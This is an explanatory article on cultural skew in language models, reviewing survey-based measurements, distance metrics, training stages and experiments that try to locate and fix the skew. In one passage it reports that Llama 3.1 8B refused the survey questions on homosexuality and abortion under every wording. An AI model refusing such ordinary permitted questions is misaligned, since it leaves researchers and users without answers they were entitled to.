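# What fixes at each stage of training reveal about the sources of cultural skew in language models

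## What is cultural skew, and when in training could it enter?

A large language model is a program that learns from large amounts of text to predict how a passage continues. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on these models. People ask them about marriage, religion and politics, and the replies contain value judgments. Since 2023, several research groups have asked the models questions from international opinion surveys and compared the replies with those of people in each country. The models tend to answer more like people in rich Western countries than like people elsewhere. Cultural skew is a systematic tendency for a model's value judgments to match some countries' populations better than others'.

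The skew also appears in ordinary advice. Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?*, gave GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash ten personal dilemmas, such as an arranged marriage or a career that the parents oppose, framed for users in ten countries. On a five-point scale from collectivist to individualist, the advice averaged 0.76 points more individualist than local survey answers would predict. The gap was widest for Nigeria, at 1.85 points. Japan was the exception, with the models treating Japanese users as more collectivist than Japanese survey answers suggest.

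Developers and researchers have tried to correct the skew by changing the text that models learn from, collecting instructions and ratings from around the world, and training models directly on survey answers. The results are evidence about where the skew comes from as well as how to reduce it. Interpreting this evidence requires knowing how researchers measure the skew and what happens at each stage of training.

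### The World Values Survey and the cultural map

The human data for the comparison come mostly from the World Values Survey (WVS), which has interviewed representative national samples since 1981 and covers almost 120 societies with a standardized questionnaire. The questions cover religion, gender equality, tolerance of foreigners, work, family and national identity. Most model studies use the seventh wave of interviews, from 2017 to 2022. An eighth began in January 2024, according to the University of Michigan's *WVS World Values Survey* page.

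Political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel condensed ten of the survey's questions into a map with two axes. The vertical axis runs from traditional to secular-rational values and measures how much weight a society gives to religion, authority and traditional family ties. The horizontal axis runs from survival values, which put economic and physical security first, to self-expression values, which stress personal autonomy, tolerance of minorities and a say in public decisions. Each country's average answers determine its position on the map.

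As populations grow richer and better educated, they tend to move toward the secular and self-expressive corner of the map. The announcement of the World Values Survey's *WVS Cultural Map* (2023) describes this shift as an "emancipatory moral progression". Readers who reject that description can still use the map, because the distance between two points measures only how far two sets of answers differ.

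### Five GPT models on the map

The best-known measurement of cultural skew comes from *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models* (Tao, Viberg and colleagues, 2023). The version published in *PNAS Nexus* in September 2024 covers five OpenAI models released between May 2020 and May 2024, from GPT-3 to GPT-4o. For human data, the study combines the WVS with the European Values Study, which asks the same questions in Europe, to get usable positions for 107 countries and territories.

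They asked each model the ten questions behind the map. The questions concern:

- happiness, trust in other people, and whether more respect for authority would be good
- signing petitions, the importance of God, and pride in one's nationality
- whether homosexuality and abortion are justifiable
- which goals a country should pursue, and which qualities children should learn at home.

The prompt told the model to answer as "an average human being" and named no country, so the replies are default answers. Because small changes in wording can change a model's reply, the researchers repeated the questions with nine variants, such as "typical person" and "world citizen". (GPT-3 got only the original wording because OpenAI withdrew it before the variants could be tested.) The researchers then converted the replies to map coordinates with the formula they had used for the human respondents, and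 averaged the results across the variants.

All five models were closest to English-speaking and Protestant European countries and farthest from African-Islamic ones. GPT-4o was closest to Finland, at 0.20 map units, and farthest from Jordan, at 4.10. GPT-3.5-turbo was 0.24 units from Sweden and 5.14 from Jordan. All five models leaned toward self-expression values to a similar degree, but they differed on the secular-traditional axis. GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4o were more secular, GPT-4-turbo was more traditional, and GPT-3 and GPT-4 were near the world average.

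Tao and colleagues then tried a remedy that needs no training. They told the model that it was an average person born and living in a particular country, and did this for each of the 107 countries and territories.

| Model | Mean distance, no country named | Mean distance, country named | Share of countries and territories that came closer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 2.39 | 2.11 | 80.4% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 3.35 | 2.83 | 72.6% |
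| GPT-4 | 2.69 | 1.65 | 77.6% |
| GPT-4-turbo | 2.71 | 1.77 | 81.3% |
| GPT-4o | 2.42 | 1.57 | 71.0% |

Prompting GPT-4o to answer as someone from Jordan reduced its distance from that country from 4.10 to 0.36. But the average distance with country prompts was still 1.57, about as far as GPT-4o's default position is from Uruguay, and the prompts made some countries worse. The distance rose from 0.20 to 2.43 for Finland and from 0.45 to 2.48 for Switzerland. GPT-4o's default answers are evidently separate from how it represents Finnish opinion when prompted, so a low default distance doesn't prove that a model can represent a country's opinions accurately. Later work has tested country prompts on newer models, including GPT-5.4 in *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment* (2026).

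The default finding has held up on other models. Nguyen and Ahmad (2026), in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, repeated the exercise with twelve models from American, European, Chinese and Saudi-Chinese developers. Ten answered enough questions to be placed on the map, and all ten fell in its self-expressive half, although changing the prompt's tone moved one by 2.4 units.

Tao and colleagues suggested three possible causes for the models' consistent lean toward self-expression, but tested none of them: the English wording of the prompts, a training corpus skewed in the same way for every model, and the values of a development team based in the United States. Nguyen and Ahmad credit Tao and colleagues with tracing the models' clustering to the composition of the training data, a stronger claim than the original paper makes.

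### Scoring agreement question by question

A point on the map reduces ten answers to two coordinates, which together account for 39% of the variation among individual respondents. It also shows only a country's average, which hides disagreement within the country. Many studies therefore compare whole distributions of answers, one question at a time. This measures survey alignment, or how closely a model's answers match those of a country's population.

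The usual dataset for this is GlobalOpinionQA, which Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues built at the AI company Anthropic and described in *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models* (2023). It contains 2,556 multiple-choice questions, 2,203 from the Pew Research Center's Global Attitudes surveys and 353 from the WVS, along with the share of respondents in each country who chose each option. One question is whether men make better business executives than women, and another is whether employers should prefer natives to immigrants when jobs are scarce. To get a model's answers, the researchers recorded the probability it assigned to each option.

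The answers of the Anthropic model they tested were closest to those of people in the United States, Canada, Australia and some European and South American countries, but could still differ widely from theirs. Asked to choose between a good democracy and a strong economy, the model gave the economy a probability of 1.35%, while 41.2% of Americans and 83.1% of Russians chose it. Naming a country in the prompt also changed the model's answers, sometimes by far too much. About 31% of Russians consider sex between unmarried adults morally unacceptable. The model gave that answer a probability of 0.8% by default and 73.9% when the prompt asked how a Russian would answer.

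Two formulas for the gap between distributions recur in this literature, and they can give conflicting results. For example, a question might have four options, from "agree strongly" to "disagree strongly". In some country, 10, 20, 30 and 40 percent of people choose them, in that order. The model's shares are reversed, at 40, 30, 20 and 10 percent.

The Wasserstein distance is the least work needed to turn one distribution into the other, where work means the share of answers moved times the number of steps. Turning the model's answers into the country's means moving 30 percent of them three steps, from the first option to the last (0.9), and 10 percent one step, from the second option to the third (0.1), so the distance is 1.0. The largest possible distance on a four-option scale is 3, when everyone on one side picks the first option and everyone on the other picks the last. Dividing by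 that maximum gives 0.33. Many papers follow *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, 2023), which compared models with groups of Americans, and report one minus this figure as an alignment score, here 0.67.

The Jensen–Shannon divergence compares both distributions with their average, which here is 25 percent for every option. It is the mean of the two distributions' divergences from that average, about 0.15 bits in this example. Durmus and colleagues calculate similarity by subtracting the square root of this value, the Jensen–Shannon distance, from one. With logarithms to base 2, the score here would be about 0.61.

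If the same pairs of shares fell on different options, with the country at 10, 40, 20 and 30 percent and the model at 40, 10, 30 and 20 percent, the Jensen–Shannon divergence would stay at 0.15 bits, because it compares the shares option by option and ignores the options' order. The Wasserstein distance would drop from 1.0 to 0.4, or 0.13 after dividing by 3, because most of the disagreement would now be between "agree strongly" and "agree". The Wasserstein distance is better for an ordered scale, since "agree" is closer to "agree strongly" than "disagree strongly" is. The Jensen–Shannon divergence suits questions whose options have no order, such as those that offer "not a moral issue" alongside "acceptable" and "unacceptable".

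Scores on the Wasserstein scale bunch near the top, which makes differences look smaller than they are. Even a complete reversal of opinion, as in the example above, scores 0.67. *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* (Liu, Kaneko and Chu, 2026) asked eight models to write out percentages for 144 WVS questions. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 scored 0.897 with the United States and 0.786 with Egypt, a gap of 0.11 that is larger than it looks on this scale.

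Some countries also score well with almost any set of answers, because their people answer much as the world does on average. Liu and colleagues therefore compared each model with the average human distribution. DeepSeek-R1 had a high score with Chile, Slovakia and Mongolia, but the human average matched all three better than the model did. For some developed countries, the model was the better match. The comparison with the human average is better evidence of cultural skew than the score alone, because it distinguishes a model that leans toward particular countries from one whose answers are close to the world average.

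### The stages of training

Companies usually keep their models' training data secret. The Allen Institute for AI, a nonprofit laboratory, publishes everything for its Olmo models, and *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes the training stages in order.

Pretraining is the first stage and by far the largest. Olmo 3 was trained on up to 5.9 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) of web pages, scientific papers and other text to predict each next token. One document might be an advice column about an eldest son who has a job offer abroad and aging parents at home. Nothing in pretraining labels the advice as right or wrong, but if most columnists urge sons in this position to go, the model learns that such advice is the likelier continuation. Two shorter stages then use the same method. Midtraining uses 100 billion tokens rich in mathematics, code and question-answering,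 and an extension stage uses long documents. The result is a base model, which continues text and has had little training as an assistant.

Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model learns to imitate example answers to prompts. An example could pair the eldest son's question with a reply that lists the considerations on each side. People wrote many early SFT examples; Olmo 3's include synthetic ones, which other models generated.

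Preference optimization trains a model on comparisons between replies. One comparison might pair a reply that tells the son to follow his own plans with one that tells him to consult his parents, and mark which is better. Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Olmo 3 uses, trains the model directly on such pairs. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) first trains a separate reward model to predict people's ratings, then trains the assistant to produce replies with high predicted ratings. In Anthropic's Constitutional AI, a model picks the better reply in some of the comparisons, based on a written list of principles.

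Olmo 3's training ends with reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics problems with known solutions, and on some general chat. The mathematics problems, at least, have little to do with cultural questions such as those about eldest sons.

For the largest Olmo 3 model, the base stages took about 47 days and post-training about nine. *From Normative Frameworks to Alignment Data* (2026) points out that alignment work starts from a model whose behavior pretraining has already shaped, and that many practitioners build on released models whose pretraining data they cannot obtain or alter.

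### Three candidate sources

English prompts, one of the causes that Tao and colleagues suggested, are not part of training, and they cannot fully explain the skew. Durmus and colleagues translated their questions into Russian, Chinese and Turkish, and the answers in Russian still resembled those of Americans, Canadians and some Europeans more than those of Russians. Wang, Jiao and colleagues (2023), in *Not All Countries Celebrate Thanksgiving*, put WVS items to ChatGPT in five languages other than English. On their version of the map, the answers were on average 0.39 units from people who speak the language of the question and 0.10 from English speakers. In newer tests, translation helps somewhat but leaves most of the distance. In the study by Liu and colleagues, asking in Chinese raised the average score with China from 0.812 to 0.837.

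That leaves the model itself. Wang and colleagues named training data, human alignment and developers' intentions as possible origins. These correspond to three candidate explanations that we can tell apart by their predictions.

**Pretraining text** could be a source of the skew, because English dominates what most large models learn from and people in rich countries write a disproportionate share of what is online. If so, base models should already show the skew. Models from different companies should share it, since they read much the same web, and a different mix of languages or sources should change it. The steady lean toward self-expression across five GPT models fits this account. GPT-3's lean gives some further support, since Tao and colleagues date the arrival of RLHF to GPT-3.5-turbo, but OpenAI had already tuned the version of GPT-3 in the study to follow instructions.

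**Suppliers of post-training data** are the people who write example answers and rate replies, and increasingly the models that do so in their place. The human feedback for the model that Durmus and colleagues studied came mainly from North Americans, whose demographics roughly matched the US census. If these suppliers are the source of the skew, it should appear, or grow sharply, between the base model and the assistant. Two assistants built from the same base, one with raters in Cairo and the other with raters in Chicago, should develop different leanings, and an assistant that learns from another model's answers should acquire that model's leanings.

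Early evidence on whether human feedback causes the skew is mixed. GPT-3.5-turbo was markedly more secular than GPT-3, and Tao and colleagues thought that bias in the human feedback might be responsible. But Durmus and colleagues varied the amount of RLHF their model received and found, to their surprise, no strong effect on whose opinions it resembled. Their comparison is cleaner, since GPT-3 and GPT-3.5-turbo differ in much besides feedback. However, they varied only the amount of feedback, not the population the raters came from.

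**Developer policy.** Companies decide what counts as a good answer when they write principles, instruct raters and choose subjects on which the model should decline to comment. If policy is the source of the skew, the skew should be strongest on subjects the rules address, differ between companies with different rules, and change when the rules change but the training text and raters stay the same. Some behavior does look like policy. For example, Nguyen and Ahmad found that Meta's Llama 3.1 8B refused the questions on homosexuality and abortion under every wording they tried.

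The skew itself is harder to attribute to policy. The principles behind the model in Durmus and colleagues' study encouraged it to consider perspectives from outside the United States, but its answers still resembled American opinion. In Jeripity Venkata's audit, advice from Claude and GPT-5.4 was more individualist than local opinion by almost the same amount (0.89 and 0.92 points), even though different companies wrote their rules. The gap for Gemini was 0.46 points. Jeripity Venkata attributes Gemini's smaller gap to its broader multilingual training and connects Claude's gap with Anthropic's written principles, but an audit of finished products cannot separate such causes.

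The candidates also overlap. A company's policy reaches the model largely through the instructions its raters follow. Reward models, which score outputs in place of the raters during RLHF, start out as pretrained language models. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) reports that they keep value biases from pretraining that preference data does not easily remove. A leaning that first appears in post-training may therefore have come from the reward model's pretraining text.

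## What can a fix prove about the origin of the skew?

A training stage that can change a model's answers is not necessarily the one that caused the skew, so attempts to fix the skew are easy to misread as evidence about its source.

### When a fix works

An experiment on American politics shows how far one training stage can shift a model's leanings, wherever they came from. For *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) collected 200 survey questions on which most Democrats give one answer and most Republicans another. They reworded some questions to build eleven training sets, in which the share of Democratic answers rose from 0 to 100 percent in steps of ten. They then used SFT to train a separate copy of one base model, Llama 3.1 8B, on each set. Among the answers that matched either party, the Democratic share ranged from 0 percent in one trained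 model to 99 percent in another.

SFT alone determined which party each copy resembled, but the result doesn't show which party the original base model favored, or why. Similarly, a developer who used SFT to bring a model closer to Jordanian opinion would have shown that SFT can strongly affect the opinions a model expresses. The model's original distance from Jordanian opinion could still have come from pretraining text, which the new examples then outweighed.

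Removing a suspected cause is better evidence of a skew's origin than adding something to offset the skew. *Tracing LLM Bias across Training* (Yahia, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) compared 25 models that differed only in their pretraining data. It tested them for social stereotypes, for example by checking whether a model assigns a higher probability to Italy being full of lazy people or diligent ones. Leaving Reddit out of one corpus brought the gender scores closer to neutral on both of the paper's tests, which makes Reddit a plausible source of some gender stereotypes. The race scores moved in opposite directions on the two tests, so they don't support the same conclusion about racial stereotypes.

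Knowing where a bias arose does not settle where to fix it, either. In a small Olmo 2 model, Yahia and colleagues found that stereotypes took hold within the first 7% of pretraining and changed little afterward. They infer that effective debiasing requires changes to pretraining. But they observed only the ordinary post-training of released models and did not test post-training meant to remove stereotypes. Liu and colleagues brought all eleven of their partisan models back to balance with a second round of SFT on a roughly even mix of the two parties' answers.

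### When a fix fails

Later training can undo an early fix. In *Helpfulness Hurts*, Seawell, Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026) started with a Llama model that had received extra training on 3,000 synthetic texts about compassion for animals. It scored 60.2% on 30 English questions about the treatment of animals, graded by another model. After SFT on general helpfulness examples, the score fell to 35.7%. After SFT on coding examples, it was 65.2%, not significantly different from the starting point. Someone who tested only the model trained for helpfulness would have seen little sign of the compassion training. The usual post-training could undo the effect of a multilingual pretraining mix in the same way.

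Other fixes are too small to show how much their stage of training can change. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* trained reward models from two bases, Llama and Gemma, on identical preference data. When scoring answers to a question about the greatest thing ever, the Llama versions favored words about individual achievement, such as "success", more than the Gemma versions did, while the Gemma versions gave higher rewards to words about relationships, such as "love". More preference data narrowed the gap, but it took roughly 100,000 comparisons to overcome it, and reward models built on a third base, Qwen, still differed from both after that many. A trial with only 13,000 comparisons, the smallest amount tested, would have made preference data look much less effective than it is.

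Whether a fix works depends on the training method as well as the amount of data. Liu and colleagues also tried to rebalance their partisan models with DPO. An even mix of opinions had been enough with SFT, but with DPO it left the models close to where they started. Rebalancing the most partisan models with DPO took a clear majority of answers from the other party. A balanced set of preferences from around the world might therefore fail to remove a skew that a set deliberately weighted against it would remove.

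### An invented two-by-two example

A well-executed fix can look useless if another training stage hides its effect. Suppose a developer trains four versions of a model, one for each combination of two kinds of pretraining and two kinds of post-training. The invented figures below are each version's distance from the survey answers of a target country, where zero would be a perfect match.

| | US post-training | Global post-training |
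|---|---|---|
| English-heavy pretraining | 0.40 | 0.25 |
| Multilingual pretraining | 0.38 | 0.15 |

Changing only the pretraining reduces the distance from 0.40 to 0.38, but with global post-training in place, the same change reduces it from 0.25 to 0.15, which is five times the effect. From the first result alone, most people would conclude that pretraining text has almost nothing to do with the skew. The difference could arise if the model learns from multilingual text how people in the target country think about family and religion, but American raters reward the same style of answer whatever the model has learned, so that this knowledge begins to show only when the raters change.

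The example also shows why it can be impossible to say what percentage of a skew comes from each stage. Changing both stages reduces the distance by 0.25. If the developer changes pretraining first, that change reduces the distance by 0.02, and changing post-training then reduces it by another 0.23. In the opposite order, changing post-training reduces it by 0.15 and changing pretraining by another 0.10. Neither division is correct, because 0.08 of the improvement appears only when both stages change.

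The best version is still 0.15 away from the country. Developer policy could explain the remaining gap, as could the English text still in the multilingual mix.

Training four versions is expensive, so researchers often compare a base model with the assistant its developer built from it, though this comparison also has a weakness. In *It's the Humans, Not the Data*, Bladon and Bent (2026) gave seven such pairs short accounts of disputes between two countries and asked which country had acted more justifiably. Bladon and Bent judged six of the seven base models near neutral. The base version of Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 showed no significant preference for or against China, but the odds that the assistant would side with China were about 18 to 1. They conclude that geopolitical bias originates in post-training.

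They also concede that they cannot tell whether post-training creates a bias or makes an existing one measurable. The models had to answer A or B, and the base version of Mistral 7B gave those two answers a combined probability of 0.0004, so its score is almost no evidence of its preferences. The result for Qwen is stronger, because its base version nearly always answered A or B and still showed no clear preference. Even so, a base model could have a bias that this kind of question doesn't detect.

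### Crossed experiments on real models

*Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky, 2025) tested all four combinations of two pretrained models and two instruction datasets, though it measured cognitive biases rather than agreement with national surveys. One of these biases is anchoring, in which a number mentioned in a question pulls the answer toward it. The models were OLMo-7B, whose finished version had been trained on Tulu-2, a set of conversations, and T5-11B, whose finished version had been trained on Flan, a collection of more than 1,000 language tasks. The researchers fine-tuned each pretrained model on each dataset separately and repeated every combination with three random seeds.

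This gave them twelve models, which they scored on 32 biases. Each score compares a model's answers to neutral questions with its answers to the same questions when they include something likely to bias it, such as an anchoring number. If the biases came from instruction data, models that shared an instruction dataset should have had similar scores across the biases, and if they came from pretraining, models that shared a base should have.

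The profiles grouped more clearly by base model than by instruction data. The silhouette score runs from −1 to 1 and rises when the members of a group resemble one another more than they resemble outsiders. It was 0.104 for groups that shared a base model and 0.028 for groups that shared instruction data. Versions of Llama 2 and Mistral that other developers had fine-tuned showed the same pattern. Itzhak and colleagues conclude that pretraining is the main source of these biases.

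That conclusion is reasonable for the models tested, but a score of 0.104 means the groups overlap heavily. OLMo and T5 also differ in size and architecture, so the experiment doesn't show that pretraining text alone causes the difference. The results of a crossed design also depend on which alternatives the researchers choose. They didn't choose Tulu-2 and Flan for expressing opposing values, which may be why swapping them had little effect. Swapping instructions written in Cairo for instructions written in Chicago might have a larger effect.

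Other results differ on which stage matters more. *Massive Supervised Fine-tuning Experiments Reveal How Data, Layer, and Training Factors Shape LLM Alignment Quality* (2025) fine-tuned each of ten base models on each of ten datasets. The fine-tuned models clustered by base model rather than by dataset when mapped by the probabilities they assign to text. That study did not examine values, but *Value Drifts* (2025) did, and it identifies supervised fine-tuning as the dominant influence on a model's final values. The answer may depend on the trait, so findings about anchoring or stereotypes are only indirect evidence about national values.

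### How stable are the measurements?

All of these comparisons assume that researchers can measure a model's values well enough to notice a change. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) tested that assumption in *Randomness, Not Representation* on five leading models of the time, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They asked 180 questions from GlobalOpinionQA and varied only the layout, such as whether the answer options ran from "very important" to "not at all important" or the reverse, and whether the model had to answer with a number or the full text of an option.

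The changes in layout often shifted a model's answers by more than the standard deviation between countries' answers to these questions, which is 0.114 on a scale from 0 to 1. Results were also unstable outside surveys, when the models rated cover letters written to reflect different cultural values. Asking the models to explain their reasoning before giving a rating significantly changed the results on three of six cultural dimensions.

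The choice of answer options can determine whether a preference appears. Earlier researchers had reported that GPT-4o values human lives differently depending on nationality. Khan and colleagues also found unequal preferences when they offered four options, none of them neutral. When they added a neutral option, GPT-4o chose it in every comparison. A fix that only made a model more likely to choose the neutral option could therefore be mistaken for one that changed its values.

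They also tested steerability by asking the models to answer as people from each of 15 countries. With one prompt, the distance between the models' answers and the human answers averaged 6.14 times the distance between one country's answers and another's. With prompts that a program optimized on half of the questions, the ratio was 1.94. Part of the gap may arise because a country's figure summarizes many respondents while the model picks one option at a time. But changing the prompts cut the ratio by about two-thirds for the same models, so a steerability score depends on the prompt as much as on the model.

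### Is the skew an artifact of the survey?

Nguyen and Ahmad measured this instability on the ten questions behind the cultural map. Their twelve models were GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and nine open models with 8 billion parameters or fewer, among them three versions of Qwen2.5 and the Arabic-focused AceGPT. Each model answered every question under 30 prompts, which combined ten descriptions of the respondent with a neutral, friendly or combative tone. Each also answered every question ten times under a single prompt, to show how much its replies vary by chance. For each model and question, they then calculated a noise-to-signal ratio:

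NSR = (σ_seed + σ_prompt) / σ_culture

Here σ is a standard deviation. The first term in the numerator is the variation across repeated runs of the same prompt, and the second is the variation across the 30 prompts. The denominator is the variation between the average answers of different models. When the ratio exceeds 1, the noise in one model's answers is larger than the typical difference between models.

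Mistral 7B's answers about the importance of God, on a ten-point scale, had a standard deviation of 2.26 across runs and 3.74 across prompts. These add up to 6.00, which is 3.16 times the standard deviation of the models' average answers to that question (1.90). The same ratio was only 0.57 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 on whether homosexuality is justifiable, but 25 of 29 alternative prompts still changed Claude's answer, so a low ratio does not guarantee a stable answer.

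Excluding refusals left 117 usable model-question pairs, and the ratio was above 1 in 49 of them (42%). The median was 0.87 and the highest value was 5.56. GPT-4o's ratio exceeded 1 on six of the ten questions, while Qwen2.5-3B's never did. Changing the tone of the prompt moved Mistral 7B by as much as 2.41 units on the cultural map, but Qwen2.5-3B by no more than 0.11. In the study by Tao and colleagues, naming a country in the prompt moved GPT-4o an average of 0.85 units closer to that country's real position. An improvement of that size could be smaller than the effect of tone.

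Nguyen and Ahmad infer from these results that the models' apparent cultural leanings come at least as much from the survey as from the training data. Their ratio only weakly supports this, because it compares models with one another and not with countries, so models do worse on the test the more widely they share a skew. For example, if every model rated the justifiability of homosexuality at 9 or 10 in a country where the average answer is 3, the models would be so alike that a little noise could push the ratio above 1, even though all of them would be at least six points from the country's average.

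The ratio also exaggerates the noise somewhat, because adding the two standard deviations assumes that both kinds of variation always push in the same direction. If they are independent, the usual method is to take the square root of the sum of the squared standard deviations. Applying that method to the figures in the study's table leaves about 37 of the 117 pairs with a ratio above 1.

Noise also does not explain why all ten models with a position on the map lean toward self-expression. If their positions were random, we would expect about half to fall on the other side. On average, the friendly and combative prompts pushed the models further toward self-expression.

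A consistent bias in the survey itself is harder to rule out. Every prompt was in English, and the ten questions might push every model in the same direction. But most of the gap remains after translation, and the individualist lean in Jeripity Venkata's audit appeared in written advice, where the models had no survey options to choose from. Nguyen and Ahmad's remaining argument is that AceGPT did not move toward Arab countries, but AceGPT refused too many questions to be placed on the map.

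The direction of the skew is therefore much better established than the position of any one model. A test of a fix avoids some of this instability if the original and altered models answer the same prompts, because a bias that affects both equally cancels out in the comparison. The bias does not cancel out if the fix also changes how the model handles survey questions, as fine-tuning on multiple-choice answers may well do.

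### A checklist for judging a fix

A convincing test of a fix has four features:

- **A matched control.** The comparison model should have the same base, training method and amount of data, and differ only in the cultural content of that data. Researchers should also repeat the training with several random seeds. Yahia and colleagues compared ten models that differed only in their seed, and the overall stereotype scores on one test varied by 3.94 percentage points. For stereotypes about physical appearance, they varied by 19.44 points.
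- **Held-out questions.** A model may learn the answers to a survey without acquiring the outlook behind them. In the experiments by Liu and colleagues, training also shifted answers to questions that the training data did not cover, but by less. *The Limits of Simulated Societies* (2026), a study of fine-tuning on World Values Survey answers, uses separate questions for training and testing.
- **Several prompt wordings.** Researchers should choose the prompts before seeing results and use them on both models. They also need to specify how they obtain the answers. *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions* (2026) found that always taking a model's likeliest next word gives significantly different estimates from sampling its answers.
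- **Spread as well as average.** If half of a country strongly agrees and half strongly disagrees, a model that always answers near the middle matches the average and represents nobody. *From Fallback to Frontline* (2026) found that post-trained models varied much less than base models when estimating human judgments, and that their average estimates were further off.

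## How much cultural content does each stage's data contain?

Researchers can also look for the source of the skew without training a model, by examining the data used at each stage. In *The Culture Funnel*, Sahu, Mofakhami and colleagues at Cohere Labs (2026) did this for 5.6 million items from ten public datasets. They argue that cultural content shrinks from one stage of training to the next, leaving models few chances to learn culturally appropriate behavior, and that better prompting alone cannot make up for this.

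### How the researchers labeled the data

Cohere's Command A model labeled each item's subject, the place it concerns and the kind of culture it involves, as well as the user's task in post-training data. A separate program identified the language. Four of the culture labels are specific:

- knowledge, meaning facts and traditions, such as public customs in the Netherlands
- preference, meaning moral, social or political attitudes, including survey-style questions
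- dynamics, meaning how people behave in a situation, such as which gift to bring to an Egyptian wedding
- bias, meaning stereotypes about groups.

A fifth label, general culture, covers looser references, such as adding up the cost of an Indian wedding in rupees. An item with any of the five labels counts as cultural.

| Dataset | Type of data | Items labeled | Share marked cultural |
|---|---|---|---|
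| CulturaX | Pretraining text from the web | 860,000 | 65.0% |
| Dolci Instruct SFT | SFT examples for Olmo 3 | 1.51 million | 12.1% |
| UltraFeedback | Preference optimization | 61,900 | 17.9% |
| OpenThoughts | Fine-tuning for reasoning | 110,000 | 0.8% |
| Aya Dataset | Crowdsourced SFT examples | 134,000 | 68.0% |
| PRISM | Crowdsourced preferences | 8,010 | 50.3% |
| ShareLM | Users' conversations with chatbots | 2.91 million | 23.9% |

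The Aya Dataset and PRISM, which both come from multilingual communities of contributors, show that post-training data can be rich in cultural content, but both are small. User prompts in ShareLM were cultural about twice as often as prompts in Dolci, which suggests that the standard datasets also differ from what people ask about.

### The part played by mathematics and code

Mathematics makes up 42% of the labeled Dolci prompts and 89% of the OpenThoughts prompts, but less than 0.1% of the CulturaX documents. Only 3.4% of Dolci's mathematics prompts and 0.1% of its code prompts have a cultural label, compared with 49% of its prompts on the humanities and arts. Sahu and colleagues see this emphasis on technical subjects as a main reason for the decline.

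Mathematics and code explain only part of the gap between Dolci and CulturaX. Without them, 21% of Dolci would be cultural, still only a third of CulturaX's share. The audit's figures also allow a rough calculation for all eleven subjects. If Dolci had CulturaX's mix of subjects but kept its own cultural share within each subject, its total would be about 26%. If it kept its own mix but had CulturaX's cultural share within each subject, the total would be about 35%. The mix of subjects therefore accounts for between a quarter and a little over half of the 53-point gap, depending on which change comes first, as in the invented two-by-two example.

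The rest of the gap comes from differences within subjects. In the humanities and arts, the cultural share falls from 88% in CulturaX to 49% in Dolci, and in medicine it falls from 30% to 6%. The counting method may explain some of these drops.

### Is the decline steady?

Cultural material makes up 17.9% of UltraFeedback, the preference data, and 12.1% of Dolci, although Sahu and colleagues describe a consistent decline from Dolci to UltraFeedback. UltraFeedback's share is lower in seven of the eleven subjects, but its overall share is higher because only 4% of its prompts are mathematics. Without mathematics and code, the two datasets are almost equal, at 20% and 21%.

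The cultural share of Dolci is probably lower than 12.1%, because the researchers did not label its sections on code and software tool use. If none of the roughly 640,000 unlabeled items is cultural, the share for the whole dataset is about 8.5%. The figures therefore support a large drop in cultural content after pretraining and a near absence of it in reasoning data, but not a decline between SFT and preference optimization.

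The starting point of 65% is also uncertain. The researchers took 100,000 English documents from CulturaX and about 10,000 in each other language, so Amharic counted as much as Russian. English was 12% of their sample but is 45% of the corpus by tokens (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023, *CulturaX*). The cultural share rises as the first few languages are added to English, so a sample in the corpus's own proportions would probably score below 65%.

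Many models also learn from a different mix of data. The four standard training datasets come from separate projects, so a given model may not have been trained on all four in that sequence. Olmo 3, the model that Dolci was made for, learned from web text that Ettinger and colleagues had filtered to keep only English. Web pages supplied 76% of its pretraining tokens, academic PDFs 14% and code 7%. If those web pages had cultural content as often as CulturaX's do, and the rest of the mix had none, the cultural share would be about half, still far above Dolci's.

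The units also differ. The audit gave Command A whole documents from CulturaX, up to 5,000 tokens long, but only the users' side of post-training data. A long web page has more room than a short prompt to mention a festival or a local dish, which could account for some of the differences within subjects. The researchers left out the answers because they assumed that an adequate answer to a cultural prompt would also be cultural. But a prompt with no cultural label can get an answer full of value judgments, which the audit would miss.

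People often disagree about what counts as cultural. Three native speakers per language labeled prompts from the Aya Dataset in English, Hindi, Arabic, French, Korean and two forms of Chinese. Krippendorff's alpha measures agreement, with 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. On the culture label, the annotators' agreement with each other ranged from 0.24 in French to 0.57 in Korean, and Command A's agreement with the majority ranged from 0.11 in traditional Chinese to 0.61 in Hindi. On the place label, most scores were above 0.7.

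These figures measure agreement on the choice among all the culture labels, so agreement on whether an item is cultural at all may be higher. Labeling errors are unlikely to explain a fall from 65% to 0.8%, but they could easily explain a difference of a few points between two post-training datasets. The human check included no pretraining documents.

### More languages and more places

When Sahu and colleagues added one language at a time to their count, starting with English, the number of places in the cultural material kept growing, but the cultural share of the data soon leveled off. That share depends more on how a dataset's creators collect the data. For example, translating mathematics problems into Swahili adds a language but almost no Kenyan or Tanzanian content.

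The cultural part of CulturaX represents places unevenly. Its 50 most frequent locations include only one African, one South American and one North American country. Material in a language can also center on one of the countries where it is spoken. Brazil accounts for 74% of the Portuguese items with an identified place, and Spain for 32% of such Spanish items, more than twice Mexico's 13%.

A larger audit, *FineWeb-CLaR* (Al Ghussin, Gavaller and colleagues, 2026), examined 30.9 billion web documents and found similar unevenness. It used web addresses to assign about a quarter of the documents to a country and sorted the content into 14 cultural categories. Each of 19 world regions had at least 50 documents in every category, but the amounts differed between regions by more than a hundredfold. There were 1.33 billion documents in British English and 546 in Chichewa from Malawi. Human agreement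 on the categories was again low (0.25 on a similar scale).

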